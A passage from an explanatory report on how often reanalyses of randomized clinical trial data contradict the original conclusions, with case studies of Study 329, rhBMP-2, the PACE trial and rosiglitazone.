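Anthony and colleagues conclude that five of the six papers directly affected the documents that cited them. That seems generous, because they could show that a paper had informed advice about a treatment only in the UK assessment, and even there the paper served mainly as a source for an economic model.

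Anthony and colleagues counted citations in policy documents early, in April 2020, when none of the papers was more than about five years old. Committees often take years to revise a guideline, and the tracking software can miss policy documents. Policy documents also rarely cited the matched articles, so papers from shared data may be no less influential than other research in the same journals.

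In 2024 Ross said that some studies using YODA's data had influenced health policies and guidelines. He listed the share of papers cited in guidelines as something his team might measure. The results Taherifard and colleagues presented in 2025 cover citations, journals and online attention, but not guidelines.

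## How often do reanalyses contradict the original conclusion?

The most often quoted figure is 35%. It comes from *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), for which Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues searched MEDLINE, a large database of medical articles, for published reanalyses of patient-level data from randomized trials. Of the 37 they found, 13 differed from the original article in what they implied about which patients, or how many, doctors should treat.

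Stanford University's press release for the study, Conger (2014), *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, went further, claiming that as many as a third of published trials could be reanalysed in ways that change their conclusions. The study can't support that, because the 37 reanalyses are far from a random sample of trials. Two later teams chose their trials before asking for the data. They found no contradictions, but they didn't get most of the data they requested.

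### Where the 35% comes from

Ebrahim's team screened nearly 3,000 articles and read 226 in full. They excluded pooled analyses and any reanalysis that tested a different hypothesis from the original trial's. The search went back to 1966, so the 37 reanalyses average fewer than one a year. Harlan Krumholz and Eric Peterson called this rarity "surprising and discomforting" in an editorial quoted in *Researchers highlight why clinical data should be more transparent* (Brennan, 2014).

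The reanalysts most often changed the statistical method (18 cases) or how they defined or measured the outcome (12). Some handled missing data differently, and others corrected errors, for example by removing ineligible patients.

Conger describes two of the cases. One trial tested sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject swollen veins in the gullet with chemicals that make the blood clot. The original article concluded that the treatment reduced deaths but did not prevent further bleeding. The reanalysis used a different statistical model of risk and concluded that the treatment prevented further bleeding but did not reduce deaths. This suggested treating patients who bleed again rather than those at the highest risk of death. The other trial compared two dosing schedules for an anaemia drug. Its conclusion changed when the reanalysts applied a threshold for starting treatment, based on blood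 level, that had been updated after the trial. The change therefore does not imply that the original researchers made a mistake.

Four of the 37 reanalyses reversed the direction of the treatment's effect, two changed its size and four changed whether it was statistically significant. At most ten reanalyses changed the result in any of these ways, so at least three of the 13 contradictions changed the advice to doctors without doing so.

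Nine of the 13 contradictory reanalyses implied that doctors should treat more patients, three that they should treat different patients, and only one that they should treat fewer. According to HCPLive, the 13 include a reanalysis of a 2001 trial that had found the drug methotrexate ineffective for scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin.

The authorship of the reanalyses may explain this pattern. Of the 37 reanalyses, 32 included at least one of the original authors. A trialist with a disappointing result has a reason to try another method, and already holds the data. Entirely independent authors wrote only five. Two of these used public data, two used data received on request, and the source of the fifth dataset is unclear. The 35% therefore mainly reflects what trialists found when they returned to their own data, and is weak evidence of what outsiders would find if they had access.

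Vedak (2014), in *Conclusions can change following reanalysis of randomized clinical trial data*, reports no significant difference between independent and original authors in how often their reanalyses changed a conclusion. Only five reanalyses were independent, so the comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

### Why published reanalyses overstate the rate

John Ioannidis, the study's senior author, told Conger that the high rate "may be partly an artifact", because a reanalysis that merely confirms the original is very hard to publish. As a made-up example, suppose researchers carry out 100 reanalyses, of which 10 contradict the original and 90 confirm it. If journals publish eight of the contradictions and 15 of the confirmations, eight of the 23 published reanalyses (35%) will contradict the original, although the true rate is 10%.

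People prefer to re-examine trials they already doubt, which pushes the rate up further. Siebert and colleagues identified 88 publications based on data from Vivli, YODA and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, only three of which were reanalyses. One contradicted the original conclusion of Study 329, an antidepressant trial that critics had long known to be misreported. Another suggested that the original analysis had overestimated the benefit, and the third agreed with the original. One contradiction in three is close to Ebrahim's rate, but researchers had specific reasons for choosing these trials too.

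However, Ebrahim's sample may be missing some contradictions that outsiders would have published. Trialists took part in most of the 37 reanalyses, and those who find that their own trial's success was an error may prefer to keep quiet about it. This could matter a good deal for trials with favourable results, about which the sample provides the least evidence.

### Studies that chose the trials first

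A better estimate starts with trials chosen without knowing what a reanalysis would show. In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) searched for all the trials that *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* had received and published since they began to require data sharing, and found 37. They obtained usable data for 17 (46%). One researcher then repeated each trial's main analyses exactly as the article described them, and consulted a statistician about any discrepancy.

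The team fully reproduced 14 of the 17 trials (82%). The other three failed for different reasons:

- One article did not explain clearly how its authors had adjusted their results. They did not reply when Naudet's team asked, so nobody could repeat the analysis.
- A trial of a brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide contained an error in its code. The article described a method that counts only each patient's first new attempt, but the code treated repeated attempts by one patient as separate observations. The corrected analysis gave the same estimate, an 83% lower rate of attempts, with a slightly wider margin of error.
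- In a trial of electrical brain stimulation for back pain, the numbers were slightly different, and one of the four analyses included one more patient than the article had reported. The original had found no effect, and neither did the reanalysis.

The team could check 16 trials, and no reanalysis contradicted the original conclusion. The same was true of three more trials, whose articles the journals had received before their policies took effect.

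This result depends partly on a lenient definition. The team had planned to count a trial as not reproduced if an estimate or its margin of error differed by more than 2%. After a couple of reanalyses, it decided that this rule was sometimes meaningless and used clinical judgement instead. At least one of the 14 successes, a malaria trial in which one estimate moved from 3.8 to 4.0, would have failed under the original rule. Dropping the rule was sensible, because no doctor would act differently on 4.0 than on 3.8, but it means that a trial described as "fully reproduced" may still have some numbers that differ from the original.

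Siebert and colleagues applied a harder test to the ten trials of newly approved medicines whose data they obtained. For each trial, their reanalyst started with the protocol but not the published article, the study report or the company's analysis plan, then wrote a new plan and registered it publicly. Two colleagues compared the results with the published ones. If they judged that the conclusions differed, the reanalyst received the company's plan and could correct any discrepancy between the two plans.

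All ten trials passed, but five needed this second step for at least one outcome. Two qualified teams can read the same protocol and analyse the data differently. In two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, for example, three estimated effects differed by more than the team's threshold. One was 1.05 in one analysis and 0.82 in the other, which the judges accepted because both figures indicate a large fall in blood sugar.

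Other discrepancies came from the reanalysis itself. In a trial of the antidepressant esketamine, the reanalyst counted 303 patients instead of 297 by mistakenly including six who had not been randomly assigned. The company had not at first supplied a clear list of those who had. In a trial of the drug cladribine, one person who had gone through screening twice appeared as two patients, and the reanalyst could not tell this from the anonymized records. An outsider who published such a mismatch without checking it with the sponsor could have wrongly accused the trialists of an error.

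This study's abstract says that 10 of 62 trials (16%) were reproduced. The team counted the 52 trials without data as not reproducible, so the 16% measures access to data. The team reproduced all 10 trials it could check.

The same group began a follow-up that would have avoided much of this problem, because it sampled 62 trials that companies had already listed on the three platforms. The owners of 90% of these had agreed to share by 2022. But Naudet reports in *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research* that slow peer review of the protocol and slow contracts led the team to withdraw its request in early 2024, with the work unfinished. The first researcher had reanalysed 21 trials and reproduced 18 (86%), and a second statistician had yet to check the other three. Some of these three may well pass too, since every trial that needed a second step in the earlier study passed.

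| Study | How the trials were selected | Reanalyses completed | Contradicted the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahim and colleagues | Any published reanalysis | 37 | 13 |
| Siebert and colleagues' count of platform publications | Any published reanalysis | 3 | 1 |
| Naudet and colleagues | Trials in two journals that require sharing | 16 | 0 |
| Siebert and colleagues | Random sample of main trials for new EU medicines | 10 | 0 |
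| Naudet's unfinished follow-up | Random sample of trials on three platforms | 21 | 3 not reproduced, second check pending |

### What counts as a successful reproduction

*Feasibility, Process, and Outcomes of Cardiovascular Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (Gay, Baldridge and Huffman, 2017) tried to reproduce the results of the SMART-AF trial with data obtained through YODA. The trial tested a catheter for treating an irregular heartbeat in 172 patients, with no comparison group. The reproduction took 11 months from proposal to final analysis. The original report found that 74.0% of patients were free of irregular rhythms after a year, compared with 76.4% in the reproduction. The gap was much wider for the success rate, which was 65.8% in the original and 75.6% in the reproduction.

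Gay and colleagues concluded that the main results were similar, and the confidence intervals around the two success rates overlap. But those intervals allow for chance in which patients enrolled, and a reproduction uses the same patients, so that kind of chance can't explain a gap of ten percentage points. The two teams must have used different records, included different patients in the analysis or defined success differently. The abstract does not give the reason. The results were more favourable to the catheter in the reproduction than in the original, so the gap gives no reason to think that the trialists exaggerated.

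The team could not reproduce some of the other analyses at all, including those of how hard the catheter pressed against the heart. Gay said in an interview, *Cardiovascular Study Demonstrates Clinical Trial Data Sharing Is Feasible* (2017), that this was mainly because data were missing from the file or the team could not find them there. Reviews list SMART-AF as a confirmed trial, which is fair for its main conclusion but not for everything in the article.

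The outcome of a reproduction can depend on who does it, as Burgwinkel and colleagues found when they gave a rectal cancer trial to five student teams. The trial had tested whether adding the drug oxaliplatin to standard treatment helps patients survive free of disease. Three teams fully reproduced the main test, and a fourth partly reproduced it. The fifth, which used different software, had to substitute a slightly different method and got broadly consistent results. Two teams also tried several other statistical models and obtained very similar estimates, so the main finding was robust as well as reproducible.

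The teams had more trouble reproducing the minor results. None of them could match the median age of the control group. They also could not match the figures for cancer returning near its original site, and later learned that the original analysis had used 19 records missing from the shared file. They could reproduce the results for different age groups only by moving the boundary between two groups by one year, which suggests that the article mislabelled the groups. One team also got a wrong answer because it chose the wrong variables.

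The organizers called the reproduction a success because at least two teams matched most of the results exactly. Having more than one team made it easier to tell whether a mismatch was the trialists' error or a team's. But the original investigators helped the students, and the organizers chose the trial for teaching, so the exercise adds little to an estimate of how often trial results can't be reproduced.

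Ross, one of YODA's leaders, said in his 2024 talk on the project's first ten years that replication studies using its data "have supported – not undermined" the original trials. He did not say how many there had been. The 2021 review of the platforms found only one reanalysis among YODA's approved requests, so the number may be very small. Johnson & Johnson, whose trials YODA shares, pays for the project through a research grant to Yale, as Ross disclosed at the start of the talk. None of the other evidence contradicts his claim, and Naudet's follow-up had reanalysed all six of its YODA trials. But nobody can check the claim without a list of the replication studies.

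### How much can ten trials rule out?

Ten trials without a contradiction are too few to show that contradictions are rare. If a share *p* of all such trials would be contradicted, the chance of finding no contradictions in ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. With a true rate of 10%, that chance is 35%, so finding none would not be surprising. The chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, only when the true rate reaches about 31%. Siebert's result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about 31%.

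Naudet found no contradictions in 16 trials, which lowers the upper limit on the true rate of contradiction to about 21%. Pooling the two samples lowers it to about 13%. The table shows how likely it would be to find no contradictions at different true rates.

| True rate of contradiction | Chance of none in 10 trials | Chance of none in 26 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 26% |
| 10% | 35% | 6% |
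| 20% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 35% | 1.3% | about 1 in 70,000 |

Adding the samples together gives only a rough estimate, because the trials were of different kinds and the two teams had different rules for what counted as a match. Even so, Ebrahim's 35% is almost certainly too high for trials whose data outsiders can obtain, at least if the reanalyst keeps to the trial's own plan. A rate of 5% or even 10% would fit the evidence. Either would mean hundreds of wrong conclusions across the thousands of trials on the platforms, so contradictions could be rare and still important. Siebert's team called for larger studies in a conference abstract for the Peer Review Congress.

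The unfinished follow-up is compatible with a wider range of failure rates, from about 3% to 36%, based on three failures in 21 before the second check.

### The trials nobody could check

These calculations treat the trials with available data as typical of the rest, which they may not be. Naudet and colleagues warn that authors who are confident in their results may share data more readily. One investigator they contacted raised the risk of "naming and shaming". Someone who suspects a mistake in an old analysis also has a reason to ignore a request for the data.

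But most of the recorded reasons for withholding data have no clear link to a trial's quality. Naudet's team had no usable data for 20 trials. For seven of them the authors never answered, and for two they agreed but then stopped replying. For six the authors refused, in two cases for personal reasons such as sick leave. A research group wanted £607 to prepare the files for another two, which the team declined to pay because others had shared for free. One request was still under discussion when time ran out, and the files for the last two trials were too poorly labelled to use. In Siebert's sample, the most common reason was that an extension of the trial was still running, which a company may say about a sound trial as easily as a flawed one.

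Siebert's team could check only ten of its 62 trials, and the reanalyses contradicted none of them. If we assume nothing about the other 52, the true rate of contradiction in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 84%. For Naudet's sample, the range is zero to 57%. Both upper limits are far-fetched, because they assume that reanalysis would contradict every unchecked trial. But if it would contradict even one in five of Siebert's unchecked trials, the rate for the whole sample would be about 17%.

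To solve this, someone would have to obtain data from trials whose owners first refused to share it, for example under a regulator's order, and compare the results with those of trials whose owners shared willingly. More reanalyses of easily available data won't solve it.

The samples are also unusual in other ways. *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* have statisticians review the trials they publish, so errors may be rarer in those trials than in trials from smaller journals. Companies expect regulators to examine the main trials of a new medicine closely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely repeats the analyses from patient-level data, as Burgwinkel and colleagues note, although its European counterpart does not. Trials that academics initiate usually get no such check. But 26 of Naudet's 37 trials had no industry funding, so the lack of contradictions isn't confined to company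 trials.

### Right sums, wrong analysis

In the migraine trial from the opening section, an independent statistician who leaves out the same 25 patients will reproduce the company's 60% and 40%, even if leaving them out was a mistake. Naudet's method could not have revealed that mistake, because the researcher followed each article's description. Siebert's method could have revealed it if the exclusion departed from the protocol, but not if the protocol itself was poor.

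This explains much of the difference between 35% and zero. The reanalyses in Ebrahim's study mostly changed the method or the outcome, whereas Naudet's team kept both the same, so a trial's conclusion can hold up in Naudet's kind of reanalysis but change in Ebrahim's. Sensible Medicine's *The Value of Reanalysis of a Clinical Trial* uses Ebrahim's study to answer people who think that trials, unlike observational research, leave little room for analytical choices. Analysts must decide, for instance, whether to group patients by the treatment they were assigned or the treatment they actually took.

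For example, a prominent article reported that the painkiller celecoxib caused serious bleeding less often than its rivals, based on results after six months. The protocol had specified results after a year, and the FDA's analysis of those did not confirm the benefit. A team could have reproduced the article's six-month analysis perfectly without discovering this.

Authors can also draw a generous conclusion from correct numbers. Siebert and colleagues found this in an esketamine trial that tested two doses. Under the protocol, the researchers were to test the lower dose only if the higher one worked. The higher dose failed, but the researchers presented the lower dose's result anyway and concluded that the trial gave "supportive evidence" for the drug. The reanalysis matched the article's numbers, so the trial is one of the ten counted as reproduced.

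Both teams also worked with cleaned data, so repeating an analysis would not reveal a miscoded side effect or an invented patient. Naudet and colleagues therefore thought their reanalyses had little chance of reaching a different conclusion.

A contradiction doesn't show which analysis is right. Neither analysis of the sclerotherapy trial was obviously wrong, and Ioannidis stressed that differing results do not show that the original researchers were biased or dishonest. A reanalyst who tries enough methods will eventually find one that changes the answer. Siebert's team guarded against this by registering its plans in advance, and a contradictory reanalysis is more credible if it was registered in the same way.

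Repeating a trial with new patients is a stricter test than either kind of reanalysis. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a review of retested clinical practices, 56% of which showed effects inconsistent with the original study. This figure is compatible with the 100% from Siebert's trials, because a correctly analysed result may still be due to chance or fail to hold for other patients.

Finally, both teams checked only the trials' main outcomes, where researchers and reviewers take the most care. Naudet and colleagues suspect that secondary outcomes and side effects would be harder to reproduce. This fits the rectal cancer and SMART-AF reproductions, where most failures involved results other than the main one.

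## What happened when a reanalysis contradicted a well-known trial?

About a third of published reanalyses contradict the original article, but few become widely known. Four of the better-known ones concern an antidepressant for teenagers, a protein that makes bone grow, two therapies for chronic fatigue syndrome and a diabetes drug. In the antidepressant and chronic fatigue disputes, the two sides agreed on much of the calculations and argued mainly about which results should count.

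### Study 329: paroxetine for depressed teenagers

In 1994, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, began a trial of paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. Researchers randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or placebo. Martin Keller and colleagues reported the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*, concluding that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for these patients.

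Outsiders obtained the data in stages. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GSK for withholding results from its trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance* signed that August, GSK agreed to give the public access to the clinical study reports of these trials and to post summaries of its other trials online. GSK could still decide "in its sole discretion" whether to give researchers any further data.

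In 2013, an initiative called RIAT (Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials) asked GSK whether it would correct the 2001 article. RIAT encourages independent researchers to republish a misreported trial if its sponsor won't. GSK did not offer a correction, and later said it did not consider the article misleading. A team of seven then sent GSK a plan for reanalysing the trial, and GSK approved it within six weeks. The company gave the team patient-level data through its new online system. After negotiation, it also provided about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which trial staff had recorded what happened to each patient.

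The team could read these forms only through a remote desktop, which was so slow that one person had to do the work. That person reviewed the forms of 93 patients, most of whom had dropped out. At least 1,000 pages were missing. Two team members complained publicly in Jureidini and Nardo (2014), *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*. GSK's chief medical officer replied that he was sorry they had difficulty, in Shannon (2014), *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis*.

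To assess the drug's benefits, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) followed the trial's protocol. The protocol's two main outcomes were the fall in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale and the share of patients who responded to treatment. It allowed each drug to be compared with placebo only if a test of all three groups together had found a difference.

| After eight weeks | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | Chance of differences this large if the drugs did nothing |
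|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 points | 9.0 points | 9.1 points | 20% |
| Patients who responded | 67% | 59% | 55% | 27% |

Patients on paroxetine improved by 1.6 points more than those on placebo, and the protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The reanalysis of these outcomes agreed with the company's own study report. The 2001 article had found no significant benefit on either main outcome. It based its claim that the drug worked on four other measures not in the protocol, such as the Hamilton scale's single item on depressed mood. Le Noury and colleagues left these four measures out of the reanalysis.

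Ten of the original trialists replied in Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016), *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*, that they, not the company, had added the measures because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young patients. They said they did this before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. The company's study report mentions an analysis plan from about two months before that point but does not include it, and GSK never supplied it despite repeated requests. If the plan existed, the trialists did not choose the measures to fit the results. Even so, the drug failed on both main outcomes, so the trial did not show that it was "effective".

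The reanalysis changed the figures for side effects much more. The table shows how many patients had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or injured themselves.

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The article and the study report had coded most of these cases as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the trial doctors' original words using MedDRA, the dictionary of medical terms that regulators now use. They also included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. The article had left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and had grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness. When psychiatric problems were counted separately, there were 103 on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

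Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the article, 5 on paroxetine against 1 on placebo, about one time in five. It would produce a gap as large as the one in the reanalysis, 11 against 2, about one time in fifty. But the second set of counts depends on judgement, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers could code three of the patients differently. They ran no significance tests on side effects themselves.

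Keller and colleagues objected that the reanalysts had examined the forms of an unrepresentative third of the patients, that only one of them had training in MedDRA, and that they knew who had taken which drug. The reanalysts say they did the coding without knowing this. Keller and colleagues also accused them of bias. One reanalyst, David Healy, had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another, Jon Jureidini, to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. Both disclosed this work in the article.

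Pooled trials are better evidence on suicide risk than either side's interpretation of one trial with 275 patients. Keller and colleagues cite an FDA analysis of all the trials of this class of antidepressants in young people, which found that the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was about twice as high on the drugs as on placebo. In that analysis, the result for Study 329 alone could have been due to chance. The FDA did the analysis about a decade before the reanalysis of Study 329 appeared.

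The reanalysts found most of their new evidence on side effects in the appendices to the study report, which were on GSK's public website. They counted 481 side effects of all kinds on paroxetine in these appendices, compared with 265 in the original article. The case report forms, which had been hard to obtain and read, added another 23. Zarin and Tse concluded that public registration and summary results would have exposed most of the problems with the paroxetine trials in children. In their view, only the miscoded side effects required detailed records of individual patients.

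The reanalysis probably changed little in medical practice, because regulators and prosecutors had already acted. US regulators had never approved Paxil for adolescents, and in 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the drug for that age group and helping to publish a misleading article.

The original article remains in print. Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) reports that when the reanalysis appeared, none of the article's 22 authors had corrected it and the journal had not published even an erratum. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of unresolved doubts, on 30 September 2025. This was ten years after the reanalysis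 and three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. By then, other papers had cited the article 451 times.

A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article is a consumer good under the law he cited. The journal's review was still open the following month, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

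### rhBMP-2: two teams, one set of data

Surgeons use Medtronic's protein rhBMP-2 to fuse bones in the spine, instead of using bone from the patient's hip. In 2011, a review in *The Spine Journal* compared the early company-sponsored articles with other records, including the FDA's. The articles attributed no complications to the protein among the 780 patients who received it, but the other records showed that complications were common.

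YODA recruited two teams to analyse Medtronic's patient-level data, one at Oregon Health & Science University and one at the University of York. The teams worked separately and published their results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2013. Both pooled Medtronic's trials, which individual articles had not done, and checked the side effects against the full records.

The York team found that bones fused about 12% more often with the protein than with a bone graft. Disability scores were 3.5 points better on a 100-point scale, too little for most people to notice. Pain soon after surgery was more common with the protein. The Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage. It also compared the data with the early articles and concluded that the articles had misrepresented the protein's benefits and harms, partly through selective reporting.

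The teams differed more over cancer. York estimated that the protein roughly doubled the risk, but its confidence interval (0.86 to 4.54) included no effect. Oregon estimated about three and a half times the risk in the first two years after surgery (1.98 to 6.00). Cancer was rare in both analyses, so counting or combining a few cases differently could change the result. If Medtronic had hired only one team, readers would have seen either a significant increase in cancer or an inconclusive one, and would not have known how much the finding depended on the analysts' choices.

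Medtronic still maintained that the product was safe and effective for its approved uses, and the product stayed on the market. The two reviews gave surgeons a reason to prefer a bone graft for many patients, but their effect on surgeons' choices is hard to separate from the effect of the earlier criticism. Ross and colleagues report that YODA's partnership with Medtronic ended in 2015, as did outsiders' access to the data through YODA.

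### PACE: a dispute over how to score recovery

The PACE trial, funded by the UK's Medical Research Council, tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome in 641 patients at six British clinics. One group received specialist medical care alone. Each of the other three also received one of cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy (gradually increasing activity) or adaptive pacing therapy, which teaches patients to stay within their limits. In 2011, the trialists reported that the behaviour and exercise therapies reduced fatigue and improved physical function more than pacing or medical care alone. In 2013, they reported that 22% of patients in the behaviour therapy and exercise groups had recovered, compared with 7 or 8% in the other two.

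Many patients distrusted these results. One of them, Alem Matthees, requested trial data from Queen Mary University of London under the UK's freedom of information law. The university refused, and in 2016 a tribunal ordered it to release the data. Matthees then joined Carolyn Wilshire and five others in a reanalysis, which they published in 2018.

Wilshire's team returned to the scoring in the trial's 2007 protocol, which the trialists had changed before analysing their data. The fatigue questionnaire offers four answers to each question. Originally, the two milder answers counted as 0 and the two more severe ones as 1, but the trialists changed this to 0, 1, 2 and 3. They also replaced a combined measure of improvement with average scores for fatigue and for physical function, and loosened the definition of recovery. Using the original rules, Wilshire's team concluded that the therapies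 had no significant effect.

The trialists replied in Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They said that statisticians had recommended changing the scoring to make the measures more sensitive and easier to interpret, and that the trial's oversight committees had approved the changes. They had also published their own analysis using the original scoring, in which the effects were similar but one planned comparison was no longer significant.

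Sharpe and colleagues also pointed out that in Wilshire's analysis, both therapies did significantly better than medical care alone until her team corrected for making several comparisons, which raises the risk of a chance finding. A common method divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Wilshire's team allowed for five or six comparisons, but the trialists thought two was right. With two, a result is significant if chance would produce it less than 2.5% of the time, but with six the limit is about 0.8%. A result that chance would produce 1.5% of the time would therefore be significant for the trialists but not for Wilshire's team, although neither had miscalculated.

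The dispute over recovery is similar. Under the original, stricter definition, only 3 to 7% of patients in each group had recovered. Sharpe and colleagues note that the rate was still about twice as high with the behaviour and exercise therapies as in the other two groups. But each group had about 160 patients, so 7% is about 11 people and 3% is about 5. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so there are too few recoveries to show whether the therapies differ. The looser definition gives a clearer difference, but it counts some people as recovered whom many patients would still call ill.

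The two sides also disagreed about whether the benefits lasted. Wilshire's team found no significant difference between the original groups about two and a half years after patients entered the trial. The trialists answered that many patients in the other groups had since received one of the two favoured therapies, which made the groups more alike. They preferred to compare each group with its own earlier scores, and found that the improvements had lasted. The later treatment is a fair reason to distrust the comparison between groups, but scores within one group can't show that the therapy caused the improvement, because some patients improve without it.

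No reanalysis can fix the trial's main weakness, which is that patients knew which treatment they were receiving and rated their own fatigue. Their expectations may have affected their answers. The trialists argue that this can't explain the results, because before treatment patients had rated pacing at least as credible as the other two therapies, and it still did worse. That argument is reasonable, but patients' expectations may have changed once treatment began.

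In 2021, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, stopped recommending graded exercise therapy for the condition and kept cognitive behaviour therapy only to help people manage their symptoms. NICE reviewed many trials and patients' experiences as well as PACE, so we can't attribute the decision to the reanalysis alone. The original PACE article has not been retracted, and Sharpe and colleagues cite other trials that found benefits from both therapies.

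### Rosiglitazone: different counts from the same trials

Rosiglitazone is a GSK drug that lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the published totals from 42 trials. Patients on the drug had 43% higher odds of a heart attack than those in the comparison groups, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of the drug's class. Regulators later withdrew rosiglitazone in Europe and restricted it in the United States.

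A large GSK trial called RECORD found more heart failure on rosiglitazone but no overall increase in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. Critics doubted how the trial had classified these events, so the FDA asked for an independent review of the trial's records. The Duke Clinical Research Institute did the review and confirmed the original findings, as *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports. In 2013, the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on rosiglitazone.

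For *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, a Yale team (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) requested patient-level data from GSK's trials through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. Their main analysis used data from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. They searched each trial's files for heart attacks, heart failure and deaths instead of relying on the totals GSK had published. In trials that earlier analyses had also covered, they found more heart attacks and fewer deaths from heart disease than appeared in the published summaries.

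The table compares the odds of each event on rosiglitazone with the odds in the comparison groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

| Event | Published totals, 2007 | Patient-level data, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| Death from heart disease | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) |
| Heart failure | no figure | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) |

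The two analyses covered different sets of trials, so the new counts explain only part of the change. The 2020 confidence interval for heart attacks also includes the 2007 estimate. The reanalysis made the link to heart attacks less certain, but Wallach's team still concluded that the drug endangers the heart, mainly by causing heart failure. According to NHS SPS's summary, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, the estimates moved closer to no effect when the team added published totals from trials for which it lacked patient-level data.

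The new counts also contained errors. When readers questioned the number of deaths the team had reported, the team no longer had the files and could not rerun its analysis. Its data use agreement had expired at about the time it submitted the article, and GSK was moving its data to another platform. Three members of the team describe these events in Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021), *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*.

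The three researchers re-examined their counts and found that they had missed deaths in four trials. GSK had supplied no separate file of deaths for three of these, so the team had searched the side-effect files, which recorded deaths inconsistently. For the fourth, ADOPT, they think GSK sent an incomplete file, perhaps because someone had removed records to protect patients' identities. GSK's own documents on ADOPT were also confusing, since one listed 48 fatal events and another 96 deaths. The first covered only the treatment period and the 30 days after it.

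These mistakes did not change the team's overall conclusion, and the reanalysis came too late to affect the main decisions about the drug. But the mistakes show that patient-level data aren't automatically more accurate than a published total. Wallach and colleagues recommend that researchers check their death counts against trial registries and articles, and that platforms let researchers keep access to the files for some years after publication.

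### A reversal that the trialists found themselves

The coding error that swapped the two groups in the lung-disease trial came to light without an outside reanalysis. The trial team retracted its 2018 article ten months after it appeared. Two statisticians then independently repeated the analysis. They found a second, minor error in how the team had filled in missing values, and *JAMA* published the corrected article, as Burgwinkel and colleagues report.

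The research team had the data, the code and the list of who had received which treatment, and it admitted the mistake, so the correction took months rather than decades. An outsider might have found the error sooner if the team had shared its code, but an outsider given only a table with the groups already swapped would have reproduced the same wrong result.

### Who can settle each kind of disagreement?

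These disagreements involve errors, selective reporting and defensible differences of method. Each requires different evidence, and a single trial can involve more than one.

| Kind of disagreement | Examples | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Swapped groups in the lung-disease trial; missed deaths in the rosiglitazone reanalysis | Anyone with the complete records and the code, most easily with the original team's help |
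| Selective reporting | Measures added to Study 329; complications missing from early articles on rhBMP-2 | Anyone who can compare the article with a dated plan and the full results |
| Defensible difference of method | Scoring and recovery in PACE; the estimates of cancer risk for rhBMP-2 | Nobody, from the same data alone; a new trial may help |

When someone finds an error, both sides can recognize the correction. If the labels on two groups were swapped, it doesn't matter who found the mistake or why they were looking.

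Selective reporting is harder to correct because the numbers in the article may all be accurate. Readers need to know what the researchers planned to report and what they left out, which a protocol and a full study report will often show without patient-level data. Outsiders have no power to make the journal act on what they find. Regulators have more influence. The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction* describes how a journal retracted its article on a trial of Amgen's drug Tavneos after the FDA examined the trial. Courts can force companies to release documents or pay penalties, but they may never decide the scientific question. The judge who dismissed the 2025 suit over Study 329 ruled on whether the lawyer could sue and did not decide whether the article was misleading.

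When analysts disagree about method, more access to the same data mostly produces more analyses. A new trial can help if both sides agree beforehand on the outcomes and how to score them. Guideline panels can decide which outcomes matter most to patients and how much confidence to place in the evidence, but they can't establish which analysis is correct.

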